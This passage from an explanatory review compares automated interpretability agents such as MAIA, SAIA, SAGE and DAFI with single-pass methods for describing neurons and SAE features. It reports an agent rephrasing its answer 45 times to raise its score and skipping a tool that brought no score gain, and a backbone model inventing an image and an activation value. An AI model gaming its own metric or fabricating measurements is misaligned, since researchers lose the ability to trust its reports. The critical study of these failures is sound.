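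The comparison included a version of MAIA with SAIA's tools and backbone, so any difference between the two should come from SAIA's checks. It also included a MILAN-style method and the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs. SAIA's descriptions predicted the recognisers' scores better than any of these, and improved over successive rounds until they were close to the true descriptions. However, SAIA uses a very similar test to decide whether to continue, so some improvement is expected.

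As a more independent check, GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the planted dependency was strong, it chose SAIA's description about 60 percent of the time against each of the three alternatives. Li and colleagues give margins of error of 2 to 3 percentage points, but they asked GPT-4 about each pair ten times, and its answers may have been much the same each time. Counting each of the 130 recognisers once widens the margin to about 8 points, which still just excludes an even split.

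SAIA's advantage was clearest on ten additional recognisers with two planted conditions each. Five required both conditions, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both conditions in four of the five, while the MAIA-style agent never found more than one. The other five responded to either condition, as a polysemantic neuron does. SAIA found both conditions in one of these, and the MAIA-style agent in none. For example, SAIA's final description of the recogniser that responds more strongly to benches that are wooden or on a beach was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

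An example shows why SAIA's check works better for "and" than for "or". Suppose the bench recogniser gives a full score of 1 and a reduced score of 0.1, and SAIA's hypothesis is that only wood matters. SAIA tests ten wooden benches and ten metal ones, and one bench in each group happens to be on a beach.

| What the recogniser needs | Mean for wooden benches | Mean for metal benches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
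| Wood AND beach | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Wood OR beach | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

In the first case, the small gap shows that something is missing, so SAIA continues. In the second, the large gap seems to confirm the hypothesis, so SAIA stops without discovering the beach. Li and colleagues also suspect that the cause is stopping after one condition, and suggest forcing the agent to explore several. Results from five recognisers of each type are only suggestive, and the agents were told to look for biases, not to describe neurons. Still, the results raise doubts about how well MAIA handled its 24 synthetic "or" neurons, for which there are no separate results.

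SAIA also did worse when the planted dependency went against a stereotype, as with a recogniser that prefers ties on women. Li and colleagues attribute this to the backbone model's expectations. The image generator also contributes, because it almost always draws a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". In a separate test, they replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the mismatch in 80 percent of these cases and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures.

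No human researchers described the 130 recognisers, so the benchmark compares agents only with one another and with the known answers. A human baseline would be useful, particularly for the "or" cases, because a person might also stop after finding the first condition.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two pretrained models, where no one had planted an answer, and checked its findings on photographs. SAIA had concluded that YOLOv8, a model that detects objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. In generated images, the average score for pedestrians was 0.54 with the crosswalk and 0.33 without it. In photographs, the scores were 0.49 and 0.07. For CLIP, the difference shrank from 0.05 in generated images to 0.02 in photographs for teachers in classrooms, and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses. All the differences were in the expected direction, but experiments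 on generated images poorly predicted how much each dependency matters in photographs.

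## Agents compared with methods that only read examples

MAIA's experiments take time and money, so they are worthwhile only if they produce better descriptions than exemplars alone. Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with two single-pass methods: MILAN, which captions a neuron's exemplars, and CLIP-Dissect, which picks a word from a long list. MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks tested, but CLIP-Dissect came close to MAIA on two of them.

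### MAIA, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

The table shows the predictive test on 100 neurons per network. "Gap" again means fitting minus neutral.

| Network | MILAN: fitting | MILAN: gap | CLIP-Dissect: fitting | CLIP-Dissect: gap | MAIA: fitting | MAIA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 1.57 | 3.37 | 2.23 | 3.50 | 2.17 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 1.05 | 3.36 | 1.81 | 3.41 | 1.66 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 1.39 |

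Neither MAIA nor CLIP-Dissect is clearly better at labeling neurons in ResNet-152 and CLIP. Images that fit MAIA's labels activated the neurons more on average, by 4 percent in ResNet-152 and less than 2 percent in CLIP. But CLIP-Dissect had a larger gap between fitting and neutral images in both networks, because the neutral images for its labels activated the neurons less.

MAIA's lead on DINO is much larger, and its true gap appears to be 2.15, not 1.39, based on the figures for individual layers. But over 90% of its lead over CLIP-Dissect on fitting images comes from layer 9, where MAIA averaged 6.31 and CLIP-Dissect 0.81. MILAN averaged 3.50 in that layer without running experiments, so the exemplars must have contained useful information that CLIP-Dissect's labels did not capture. Experiments probably explain only part of MAIA's lead.

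CLIP-Dissect may also have been at a disadvantage. If it contributed no test prompts, its labels could be tested only with prompts written for other descriptions.

MAIA clearly outperformed MILAN in the test with crowd workers. Workers who read MILAN's descriptions picked the right set of images 66 percent of the time for ResNet-152, 57 percent for CLIP and 48 percent for DINO. Accuracy was 12, 8 and 19 points higher with MAIA's descriptions. The test did not include CLIP-Dissect.

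However, MAIA and MILAN differ in more than their use of experiments. MAIA uses GPT-4V, which would probably write better captions than MILAN's small model even from the same exemplars. Isolating the value of experiments requires comparing the same model with and without them.

### Removing MAIA's tools

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared versions of MAIA on the neurons that the human researchers had described, about 25 per network. One version could only look at exemplars. The others could generate images, using either Stable Diffusion or the newer DALL-E 3.

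| Network | Exemplars only: fitting | Exemplars only: gap | Stable Diffusion: fitting | Stable Diffusion: gap | DALL-E 3: fitting | DALL-E 3: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 1.99 | 3.56 | 2.23 | 4.64 | 3.11 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 0.44 | 3.62 | 1.87 | 4.34 | 2.44 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 2.15 |

Generating images with Stable Diffusion made a large difference for CLIP, a moderate one for DINO and almost none for ResNet-152. With so few neurons, the smaller differences could be noise.

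The Stable Diffusion figures are also ambiguous. The paper mentions a version of MAIA that could generate images but not retrieve exemplars, and concludes that neither reduced version matched the full agent. But the published figures cover only three versions, so the Stable Diffusion one must be either the full agent or the agent without exemplars. If it is the agent without exemplars, the figures show how experiments and exemplars compare as sources of evidence, but not how much experiments add to exemplars.

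Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 improves MAIA and that the quality of its tools may limit the agent. Scores rose on two networks but fell slightly on DINO, and the gains may partly come from using the same generator for the experiments and the test. For example, if a neuron responds to glossy surfaces and DALL-E 3 draws every toy car with a glossy finish, the agent might conclude that the neuron responds to toy cars. The test images would also show glossy toy cars, so they would activate the neuron and appear to confirm the mistake, even though a photograph of a dull wooden toy car would not activate it. Testing with photographs, or with a generator that no version of the agent had used, would avoid this problem.

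### A test across the whole activation range

Oikarinen and colleagues compared MAIA with four single-pass methods on 200 neurons, half from ResNet-50 and half from a vision transformer. Crowd workers marked which images contained each described concept, and the team correlated the workers' answers with the neuron's activations, including weak activations. MAIA's average correlation was 0.125, compared with 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.195 for Linear Explanations, which chooses the concept that best fits a neuron's activations across their whole range.

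Two members of the team had developed CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, so they had an interest in the result. But the workers judged only whether a concept was present in an image, which makes favouritism unlikely. The comparison may still favour Linear Explanations because it uses SigLIP, an image and text model that the team also used to select images and interpret the workers' answers. When the team interpreted the answers without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks.

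Another method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses language models to describe exemplars but runs no experiments. It averaged 0.120, almost the same as MAIA, with a much smaller language model than MAIA's GPT-4o. It did better on ResNet-50 and worse on the vision transformer. On this measure, MAIA's experiments and stronger model together brought no consistent improvement.

Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that MAIA was held back by uneven description quality across neurons, as well as by its focus on high activations. The first run produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons, so the team had to run MAIA on them again. They also suggest that MAIA might do better on SAE features, where high activations account for more of the feature's behavior. The result mainly shows that experiments aimed at high activations do not help to explain weak ones.

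### Choosing neurons for a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested whether MAIA's findings are useful in practice, using the dog-breed network, a small ResNet-18 they had trained on generated images of four breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, such as a beach or snow. The test images paired breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that relied on backgrounds would make mistakes.

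MAIA examined the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer and chose 22. The team then trained a simple classifier on the activations of those 22 neurons, using images with the *original* pairing of breeds and backgrounds.

| Neurons used | Number | Images with balanced backgrounds? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| Most informative | 50 | No | 0.779 |
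| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| Chosen from MILAN's captions | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's captions of exemplars | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Statistical choice | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

MAIA's selection of neurons reduced the share of mistakes from 26.9 to 16.3 percent. This is good evidence that experiments help, because the exemplars rarely separate breed from background, while MAIA could separate them by generating images of a corgi in the jungle and a labrador on the beach. Selecting neurons from GPT-4V's captions of the exemplars worked no better than selecting them at random, although MAIA used the same model.

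The comparison with captions is not entirely fair, though. MILAN and GPT-4V only described the neurons, and a person then picked those whose captions mentioned dogs rather than backgrounds. MAIA's prompt, by contrast, gave it strict criteria for rejecting neurons. Giving GPT-4V the exemplars and that prompt, without letting it run experiments, would show how much the prompt alone contributed.

The setting also gave MAIA an advantage. The dog images were generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA's image tool was version 1.5 of the same generator. Its experiments therefore used images much like the network's training images, which would be harder to arrange for medical scans, for example.

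With images that had balanced backgrounds, ordinary statistics did about as well as MAIA or better. Using 320 such images was enough to reach an accuracy of 0.865 with 22 neurons. So the agent is most useful when balanced data are not available, since it can generate the missing combinations.

### SAGE tests several hypotheses

Most later comparisons involve language models, where experiments are cheaper because the agent can write its own test sentences. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent of this kind for SAE features, with GPT-5 as its backbone. It works in five steps:

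1. Read the ten texts with the highest activations and propose four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, write a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
3. Run the text through the model and record the feature's activation.
4. Accept the hypothesis, reject it, revise it, or keep it and try a different text.
5. Combine the accepted hypotheses into a description.

The baseline was Neuronpedia's single-pass method, which also used GPT-5 and the same exemplars. Han and colleagues scored descriptions of ten features from each of four layers in three models in two ways. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from a description that raise the feature's activation above half of its highest value on the exemplars. Predictive accuracy is a form of simulation score. The table averages the published results over layers.

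| Model | Generative: single-pass | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: single-pass | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubled generative accuracy but improved predictive accuracy much less. One reason is that generative accuracy is measured much like the agent's own experiments, in which it writes texts and checks whether they activate the feature. Generative accuracy also favours narrow descriptions. A description that covers only one of a feature's three triggers can score 1, because every sentence written from it may activate the feature. Predictive accuracy, which also uses texts with medium and low activations, penalises such omissions more.

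Some of the corrections are still convincing. The single-pass method described a feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't". In another case, the single-pass method described a Gemma feature as responding to code that coordinates parallel processes, especially locks. SAGE's experiments mostly confirmed this. They also showed that the feature doesn't respond to door locks, but few readers of the original description would have expected it to.

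### Feedback without new inputs

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses neurons with several triggers. Its system has GPT-4o describe a neuron's exemplars in detail, splits the descriptions into separate conditions, and groups similar conditions together. It then rewrites each group's description for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o proposes eight versions, and the system keeps the one that best predicts activations on held-out text.

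The only baseline with published scores is the same system without the rewriting. Across four layers in each of three language models, rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.47 to 0.55. Every layer improved by about 0.05 to 0.10.

NeuronScope never writes a new input to test a hypothesis, so this result is evidence that feedback helps rather than evidence about experiments. Some of the gain may also come from choosing the highest-scoring of up to 40 candidates per group, since that score is likely to benefit from luck, and the paper does not mention a separate set of texts for the final score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated rewriting takes more computing than a single pass.

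### One description against four

A similar problem affects a larger comparison in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026). The paper's agent starts with a single-pass description and revises it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It then ranks the versions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the size of the difference between the two groups.

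One of the revised descriptions ranked first for 64 percent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the backbone, 79 percent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 percent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as evidence that revision consistently improves descriptions.

However, a single original competes with as many as four revisions. If k revisions and the original are all equally good, the chance that a revision comes first is

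k / (k + 1),

which is 80 percent for k = 4. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore about what chance would produce if all four revisions took part, and the result for GPT-4o mini is worse. The agent can stop early, which lowers the figure expected by chance: to 67 percent with two revisions, for example. A fairer test would have the agent choose one final description and compare it with the original on new texts.

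Individual cases suggest that the revisions can still help. For one feature, the single-pass description was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions mentioned that the texts were in informal French, and all ranked above the original. For another feature, the agent found no single satisfactory description and reported that the feature had several unrelated triggers.

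### DAFI and the value of near misses

The clearest figures on how much revision adds come from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. Their agent, DAFI, describes what activates an SAE feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. To test the first description, it writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activate the feature and B is the share of the near misses that don't, then

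input score = 2AB / (A + B).

A description that is much too broad might have A = 1 and B = 0.4, for a score of 0.57. Unlike SAGE's generative accuracy, the input score directly tests the description's boundaries. But it can miss a trigger that the description leaves out, unless one of the near misses happens to contain it.

On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's initial descriptions, written from Neuronpedia's exemplars, scored 82.1 percent, and up to ten rounds of revision raised this to 91.4 percent. SAGE's finished descriptions scored 78.3 percent, lower than DAFI's initial ones, so the model, the instructions and the choice of score can matter more than whether an agent runs experiments. DAFI also had an advantage because it saw its input score during revision, while SAGE worked towards a different goal.

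Revision helped more when the initial evidence was weaker. In one experiment, DAFI had no exemplars. Instead, it inserted every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and looked for those that activated the feature. Revision raised the score of its descriptions from 72.7 percent to 88.5 percent. This approach could help someone who wants to study a few features without first running a large collection of text through the model.

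DAFI also changes a feature's activation and records which words become more or less likely to come next. A feature that activates on words about cats might make the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". Among features with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what effect they have, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 percent.

A single-pass method that describes a feature from such changes scored 27.8 percent on DAFI's test of output descriptions, while DAFI scored 66.7 percent. But DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, nearly 160 times the single-pass method's total of about 4,800. SAGE used 796,000. With no budget limit, Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, did slightly better than DAFI on the input score, reaching 94.0 percent on a smaller set of 25 features, but it used 13.3 million tokens per feature.

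### An agent that tied with the standard tool

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a study on the forum LessWrong, started by checking how often single-pass descriptions fail. They examined 50 descriptions of Gemma-2-2B features from Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used tool, and found 19 of them (38 percent) faulty:

- Seven did not match the range of inputs that activate the feature.
- Seven described inputs although the feature seemed to be mainly about the model's next word.
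- Three were unclear or too long, including one of 89 words for a pattern that took 14 to describe.
- Two were wrong. One gave "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

These are the researchers' own judgements, but the list suggests room for improvement. They built an agent to correct such faults. It could sample activations of all sizes, write near-miss examples, try to refute its own hypothesis, and change the feature's activation while the model wrote text. They then scored its descriptions of 27 features alongside Delphi's and those of human interpretability experts, who used Neuronpedia and could run similar tests.

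| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Text similarity | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The agent and Delphi each had the best score on 13 features, and the human experts had the best score on one. The study's summary compares the average scores of the agent and Delphi with a figure of 58 percent for the experts, but that figure is the experts' detection score, and their average was 67.6 percent.

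Both automatic methods scored far higher than human experts, but the examples suggest that their explanations were not far better. An expert described one feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description had a detection score of 59 percent, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent. The expert's description covers everything in Delphi's and adds two rarer cases. Another expert recognised that a feature predicts words related to applications, but scored 55 percent, compared with Delphi's 85.5 percent.

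Parkhamchuk and Payne say the experts' descriptions were harder for the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to apply because the experts had tried to cover weak activations and exceptions. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' view that the experts' descriptions were more accurate. Asking other people to predict activations from all three sets of descriptions would test the explanation.

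The same problem affects the comparison between the agent and Delphi. The agent could see its scores while it worked, and as the researchers adjusted its instructions, they noticed that its descriptions became more like Delphi's. In one run, it tested four theories and then rephrased its answer 45 times to gain 2 percentage points. It rarely used the tool for changing activations, since using it did not improve its scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi.

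The tie doesn't show that experiments are useless, because a score that penalises careful human descriptions is unlikely to reward an agent for the same care. When Parkhamchuk and Payne ran the agent on features that Delphi had described wrongly, it corrected some of the descriptions. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature's activation to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns related to television.

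*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, reports that a describer that works from exemplars and runs no experiments equals a human expert on automated metrics. If those metrics have the same bias, matching an expert is easier than it sounds. Still, the result means that when an agent matches human experts on such metrics, this is not evidence that it needed its experiments.

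### When experiments are worth the cost

Experiments should help most when the true cause of a neuron's activation nearly always appears together with something else. Suppose a neuron responds to bow ties, and a share c of all images with bow ties also show a dinner jacket. If the 15 exemplars are typical of such images, the chance that all of them show a jacket is

c¹⁵.

The chance that no exemplar rules out the jacket is about 1 in 33,000 when c = 0.5, but 86 percent when c = 0.99. The dog images were close to c = 0.99, which may be why MAIA's experiments made such a difference there.

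Neurons with several triggers are harder to explain. If a trigger appears in 5 percent of the images that strongly activate a neuron, the chance that it is missing from all 15 exemplars is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent. The agent then has to propose the trigger without having seen an example of it, as with the truck-or-train neuron. Looking at more examples, including some with weaker activations, may take less compute and work better than running experiments. This would fit the success of Linear Explanations, which runs no experiments but uses the whole activation range.

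Experiments add little when the exemplars already make the answer obvious. In five of the features in Parkhamchuk and Payne's data, a single token accounts for at least half of the total activation. Delphi averaged 89.5 percent on these features and the agent averaged 91.6 percent, a small difference given that there are only five.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, and MAIA cost up to about $1.16 per neuron in Oikarinen and colleagues' test. Both are affordable for a study of a few dozen neurons. But running Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent on the 1.5 million GPT-2 features that EleutherAI described for $1,300 would cost between $585,000 and $2.55 million. At that scale, it makes more sense to describe every feature with a single-pass method, test each description on a few near misses, and use an agent only where the description fails.

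## Errors in the agents' experiment records

The record of an agent's run can show why a particular description is wrong, which an average score can't. MAIA's records contain its programs, the images it requested, the activations and its changing hypotheses. Rott Shaham and colleagues have put full logs online. They give examples of several kinds of error in their paper but don't report how often each one occurs.

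### The underwater image

In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more strongly than the exemplars. It then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that image. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and report that MAIA sometimes does the same when a generated image produces higher activation than the exemplars. The term usually means favouring evidence for an existing belief, but here MAIA seems to have drawn a new conclusion from one result and not tested it.

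One strong activation is weak evidence of which part of an image caused it. Suppose a neuron responds to round shapes, and the agent generates an image of a diver with a large round mask among fish in blue light. The activation may be high only because the mask is large and sharp, but an agent that tests no further images could label the neuron "divers underwater". Testing images of the same mask on a table, or of fish without a diver, would expose the mistake.

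The wording of MAIA's prompt may have contributed, because it includes an instruction to update hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. Suppose the diver scores 12 and three images of round objects on land score 9, 10 and 9, about the same as the exemplars. These results suggest that roundness matters and water adds little. But none of the new images beats 12, so an agent that followed the rule literally would keep the hypothesis "divers underwater". The experiment log could have had a similar effect, since its reminder to continue appears only when activations fall below a threshold set by the exemplars. This explanation is inferred from the instructions. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't propose it, and they report no runs with a different rule.

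### Conclusions from a few tests

Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. If a share p of the images that fit a description activate the neuron, the chance that n independent test images all do so is

pⁿ.

A description that is right half the time has a 12.5 percent chance of passing a test of three images. One that is right 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance, and the test would need 14 images to bring that below 5 percent. The prompt in *AnyBottle* recommends experiments of one to three images or edits, so an agent that uses it needs to combine results from many rounds.

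*AnyBottle* reports an overly specific label from its own agent. The agent called one SAE feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several images that activate it seem to show the handle and trigger housing of a chainsaw. The active regions consistently contain a mechanical part with a handle, so a broader label would have fitted. *AnyBottle* tentatively attributes the confusion to the dataset, which has a category for chainsaws. Small experiments may also have caused the error, but the paper doesn't show the run, so this can't be checked.

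Even two dozen tests can give unstable results. For each description, the agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compares its 12 test texts with its 12 controls by computing an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on the first group − mean activation on the controls) / standard deviation

For a feature that responds to informal French, two of the revised descriptions are nearly the same. Both mention French syntax and colloquial expressions in discussions about technology and troubleshooting, but the first calls the discussions informal and the second calls the syntax informal. The first description has a very large effect size of 2.24. The second has an effect size of −0.72, which means that the control texts activated the feature more than the texts meant to activate it. The small difference in wording can hardly explain this gap, so the test texts are probably responsible. An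 agent that had seen only one of the two results could have accepted or rejected the same idea depending on which sentences it happened to write.

### When an image doesn't show what the agent asked for

MAIA can also reason correctly from a faulty image. Its editing model, InstructPix2Pix, sometimes fails to remove an object, removes the wrong one, or changes too much or too little of the picture. It does poorly on instructions that describe where an object is relative to others, and on unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. The image generator, Stable Diffusion, is unreliable when a prompt contains "without", as in "a flagpole without a flag". It may also add or omit objects, or give a colour or other attribute to the wrong object. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that these errors sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong answer.

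The next table shows how this could happen with a neuron that responds only to bow ties.

| Instruction | What the tool produces | Activation | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the bow tie with a plain shirt | The bow tie is still there | Stays high | Bow ties don't matter |
| Replace the hat with a cap | The hat is still there, but the bow tie is gone | Falls | The neuron responds to hats |
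| Make the man laugh | He laughs, but his bow tie has become a long tie | Falls | The neuron responds to serious faces |
| Draw a man without a bow tie | A man with a bow tie | High | The neuron responds to men |

How much an unchanged activation proves depends on how reliable the editor is. Suppose the editor leaves the bow tie in place in a share f of its attempts. If the neuron needs the bow tie, the activation stays high with probability f. If the bow tie is irrelevant, it always stays high. The result therefore favours "irrelevant" by odds of only

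1 / f,

or 4 to 1 if a quarter of edits fail. Three such results would raise the odds to 64 to 1 if the failures were independent. But an editor that can't follow an instruction for one portrait will probably fail on the next one too, so repeating the edit may add little.

Checking the image is more useful. In the first and last rows, MAIA's masked image should show a bow tie in the active region, so a careful agent could notice the failure. The failure is harder to notice in the second and third rows because the activation has fallen and the mask may highlight something irrelevant. The agent would have to compare the full images from before and after the edit.

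### Errors made by the backbone

In early 2024, some models could not report their results reliably. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaVA-Next as backbones in place of GPT-4V. When Gemini received the result for "a dog standing on the grass", it reported a cat lying on the grass with an activation of 14.21. It had made up both the image and the number. Both models also copied the sample programs and often proposed hypotheses unrelated to the results.

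Gemini sometimes called the exemplar function from the wrong class, and much of LLaVA-Next's code would not run. These programming errors produce an error message, so they are less dangerous than invented activations, which look just like measurements. LLaVA-Next also tended to analyse only the last of several images.

These models are now nearly three years old, and their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Models that researchers could run themselves improved slowly at first. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that such models still didn't work well with MAIA. They failed to write executable code, accepted only one image at a time, and lost track of images when the prompt was long. But by October 2026, *AnyBottle* was using local models to run a simplified MAIA and produce labels.

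Logs from an agent with a stronger underlying model show subtler problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 to study the components of known circuits rather than single neurons. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

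The experiments in the published excerpts have a clear purpose. One circuit helps a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test whether an attention head in this circuit works only with verbs of giving, the agent wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also tried a company and a client instead of two people, to test whether the head works only with human names.

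The first of these tests changes more than the verb, though. It also changes the names, the place and the sentence structure, and it repeats the first of the two names instead of the second. If the head behaves as before, the agent has learned that the head's role is fairly general. But if the behaviour changes, any of these differences could be the cause. MAIA has the same difficulty when it compares two separately generated images, but a text agent can easily avoid it by changing only the verb.

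### What the safeguards achieve

MAIA's main protection against biased interpretation is a fresh instance of GPT-4V that describes images without access to the earlier experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues varied the exemplars and the image generator when they tested MAIA's tools, but they did not measure the effect of the separate describer, since they report no version without it.

The agent's prompts may also influence the describer. The function takes a title for each image, and the sample programs use the agent's own prompts as titles. The specification doesn't make clear whether the describer receives these titles or whether they only label its answers. If it does receive them, the title "a flagpole without a flag" could affect how it describes a picture that still has the flag.

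Another safeguard is to make the agent consider several explanations. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues must state three to five plausible hypotheses in every round. Its final explanations were still not consistently better than those the same model gave after reading a fixed set of experimental results once. That comparison covers the whole cycle of experiments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of requiring several hypotheses. It also scores only the final explanation, so an agent gets no credit for ruling out alternatives.

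Marin-Llobet and Ferrando go further and make the search for counterexamples part of the stopping rule. In their paper, a run counts as finished when three conditions hold:

1. The same description has stayed in first place over consecutive rounds.
2. Its average rank has improved by less than 0.5.
3. New control texts have revealed no further counterexamples.

An agent that followed this rule could not stop after one striking result. However, the system prompt published with the paper gives a looser rule. By default, the agent may stop once its description predicts at least 80 percent of 24 test cases correctly and its confidence reaches 85 percent, and it stops after three rounds in any case. A description that is right 70 percent of the time would reach the required 20 correct answers in 11 percent of rounds. Over three rounds with new test cases, the chance that it passes at least once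 is

1 − (1 − 0.11)³ ≈ 0.30.

The confidence requirement may prevent some of these false passes, but the confidence figure comes from a language model.

In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's logs, keeping the original description in the ranking helped. The feature had several unrelated triggers, and the original description was about medical research. The revisions moved to pharmacology and geometry, then added compound words and finally patterns from Spanish grammar. All four ranked below the original, so the system kept the simple description instead of an increasingly elaborate one. The researchers did not compare versions of the agent with and without these safeguards.

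SAIA's test of its own conclusion has the clearest measured benefit. But GPT-4 rated SAIA above a MAIA-style agent only about 60 percent of the time, so in many cases the extra check did not help.

### Why people still check the results

Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight of AI systems". They say it needs supervision to catch errors such as confirmation bias and failed edits, and they warn that absence of evidence from MAIA "is not evidence of absence".

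An unsuccessful search for failures is some evidence that a classifier has none, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find them. If the classifier fails in a share q of settings and the agent tests n settings at random, it finds no failures with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 20 settings and a failure rate of 10 percent, this probability is 12 percent. An agent that chooses familiar settings, or whose tools can't produce unusual ones, will miss failures more often.

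One of MAIA's results may illustrate this. When the team asked it to look for biases in an image classifier, it reported uniform behaviour for the category "flagpole". The team also gives "a flagpole without a flag" as an example of a prompt that Stable Diffusion can't follow reliably. If the classifier recognised flagpoles mainly by their flags, MAIA might have been unable to discover it, because Stable Diffusion kept adding flags. Nobody has shown that the classifier relies on flags, but a person looking through the test images could at least see whether they included any bare poles.

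Human review is practical only for a limited number of descriptions. *AnyBottle* recommends it before anyone relies on the labels, and its method leaves 34 concepts to label for a simple image dataset and 447 for a dataset of skin lesions. At five minutes per label, review would take about 3 hours for the first dataset and 37 hours for the second. Reviewing the full set of 8,192 features would take about 680 hours. A reviewer who looked at the most activating images would probably notice the chainsaw handles, but would need weaker activations or new experiments to notice a trigger that those images don't contain.

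## Repeating published human analyses

Researchers can also check an agent by giving it a network that people have already analyzed and seeing whether it reaches the published conclusions. Haklay and colleagues, who include Tamar Rott Shaham, a lead author of MAIA, did this with their agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. Its explanations came close to the human ones but did not consistently match them. The study also shows that agreement with a published account is a weak test, because human accounts can be wrong and a language model may have read them.

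These circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers, not single neurons, so the results apply to MAIA only indirectly. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer processes each token's list separately. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, but the agent treats the whole layer as one component.

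### Six circuits that people had explained

The best-known of these circuits performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that names Mary once and John twice and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". According to the human account, some attention heads detect that John's name is repeated. Other heads use this signal to steer the "name mover" heads away from John, and these copy Mary's name to the end of the text.

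Haklay and colleagues collected six human accounts of this kind. The table's last column shows how many of each circuit's components are in its largest group.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Complete a year so that it is later than another | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
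| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The agent receives the list of components, so it doesn't have to find the circuit. It studies one component at a time, starting with 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. It can then run three kinds of experiment:

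- Attention patterns show how much a head draws on each earlier token.
- The logit lens translates a component's output into predicted tokens. It computes p = softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the output, LN rescales it, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
- Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, and measures how the model's prediction changes.

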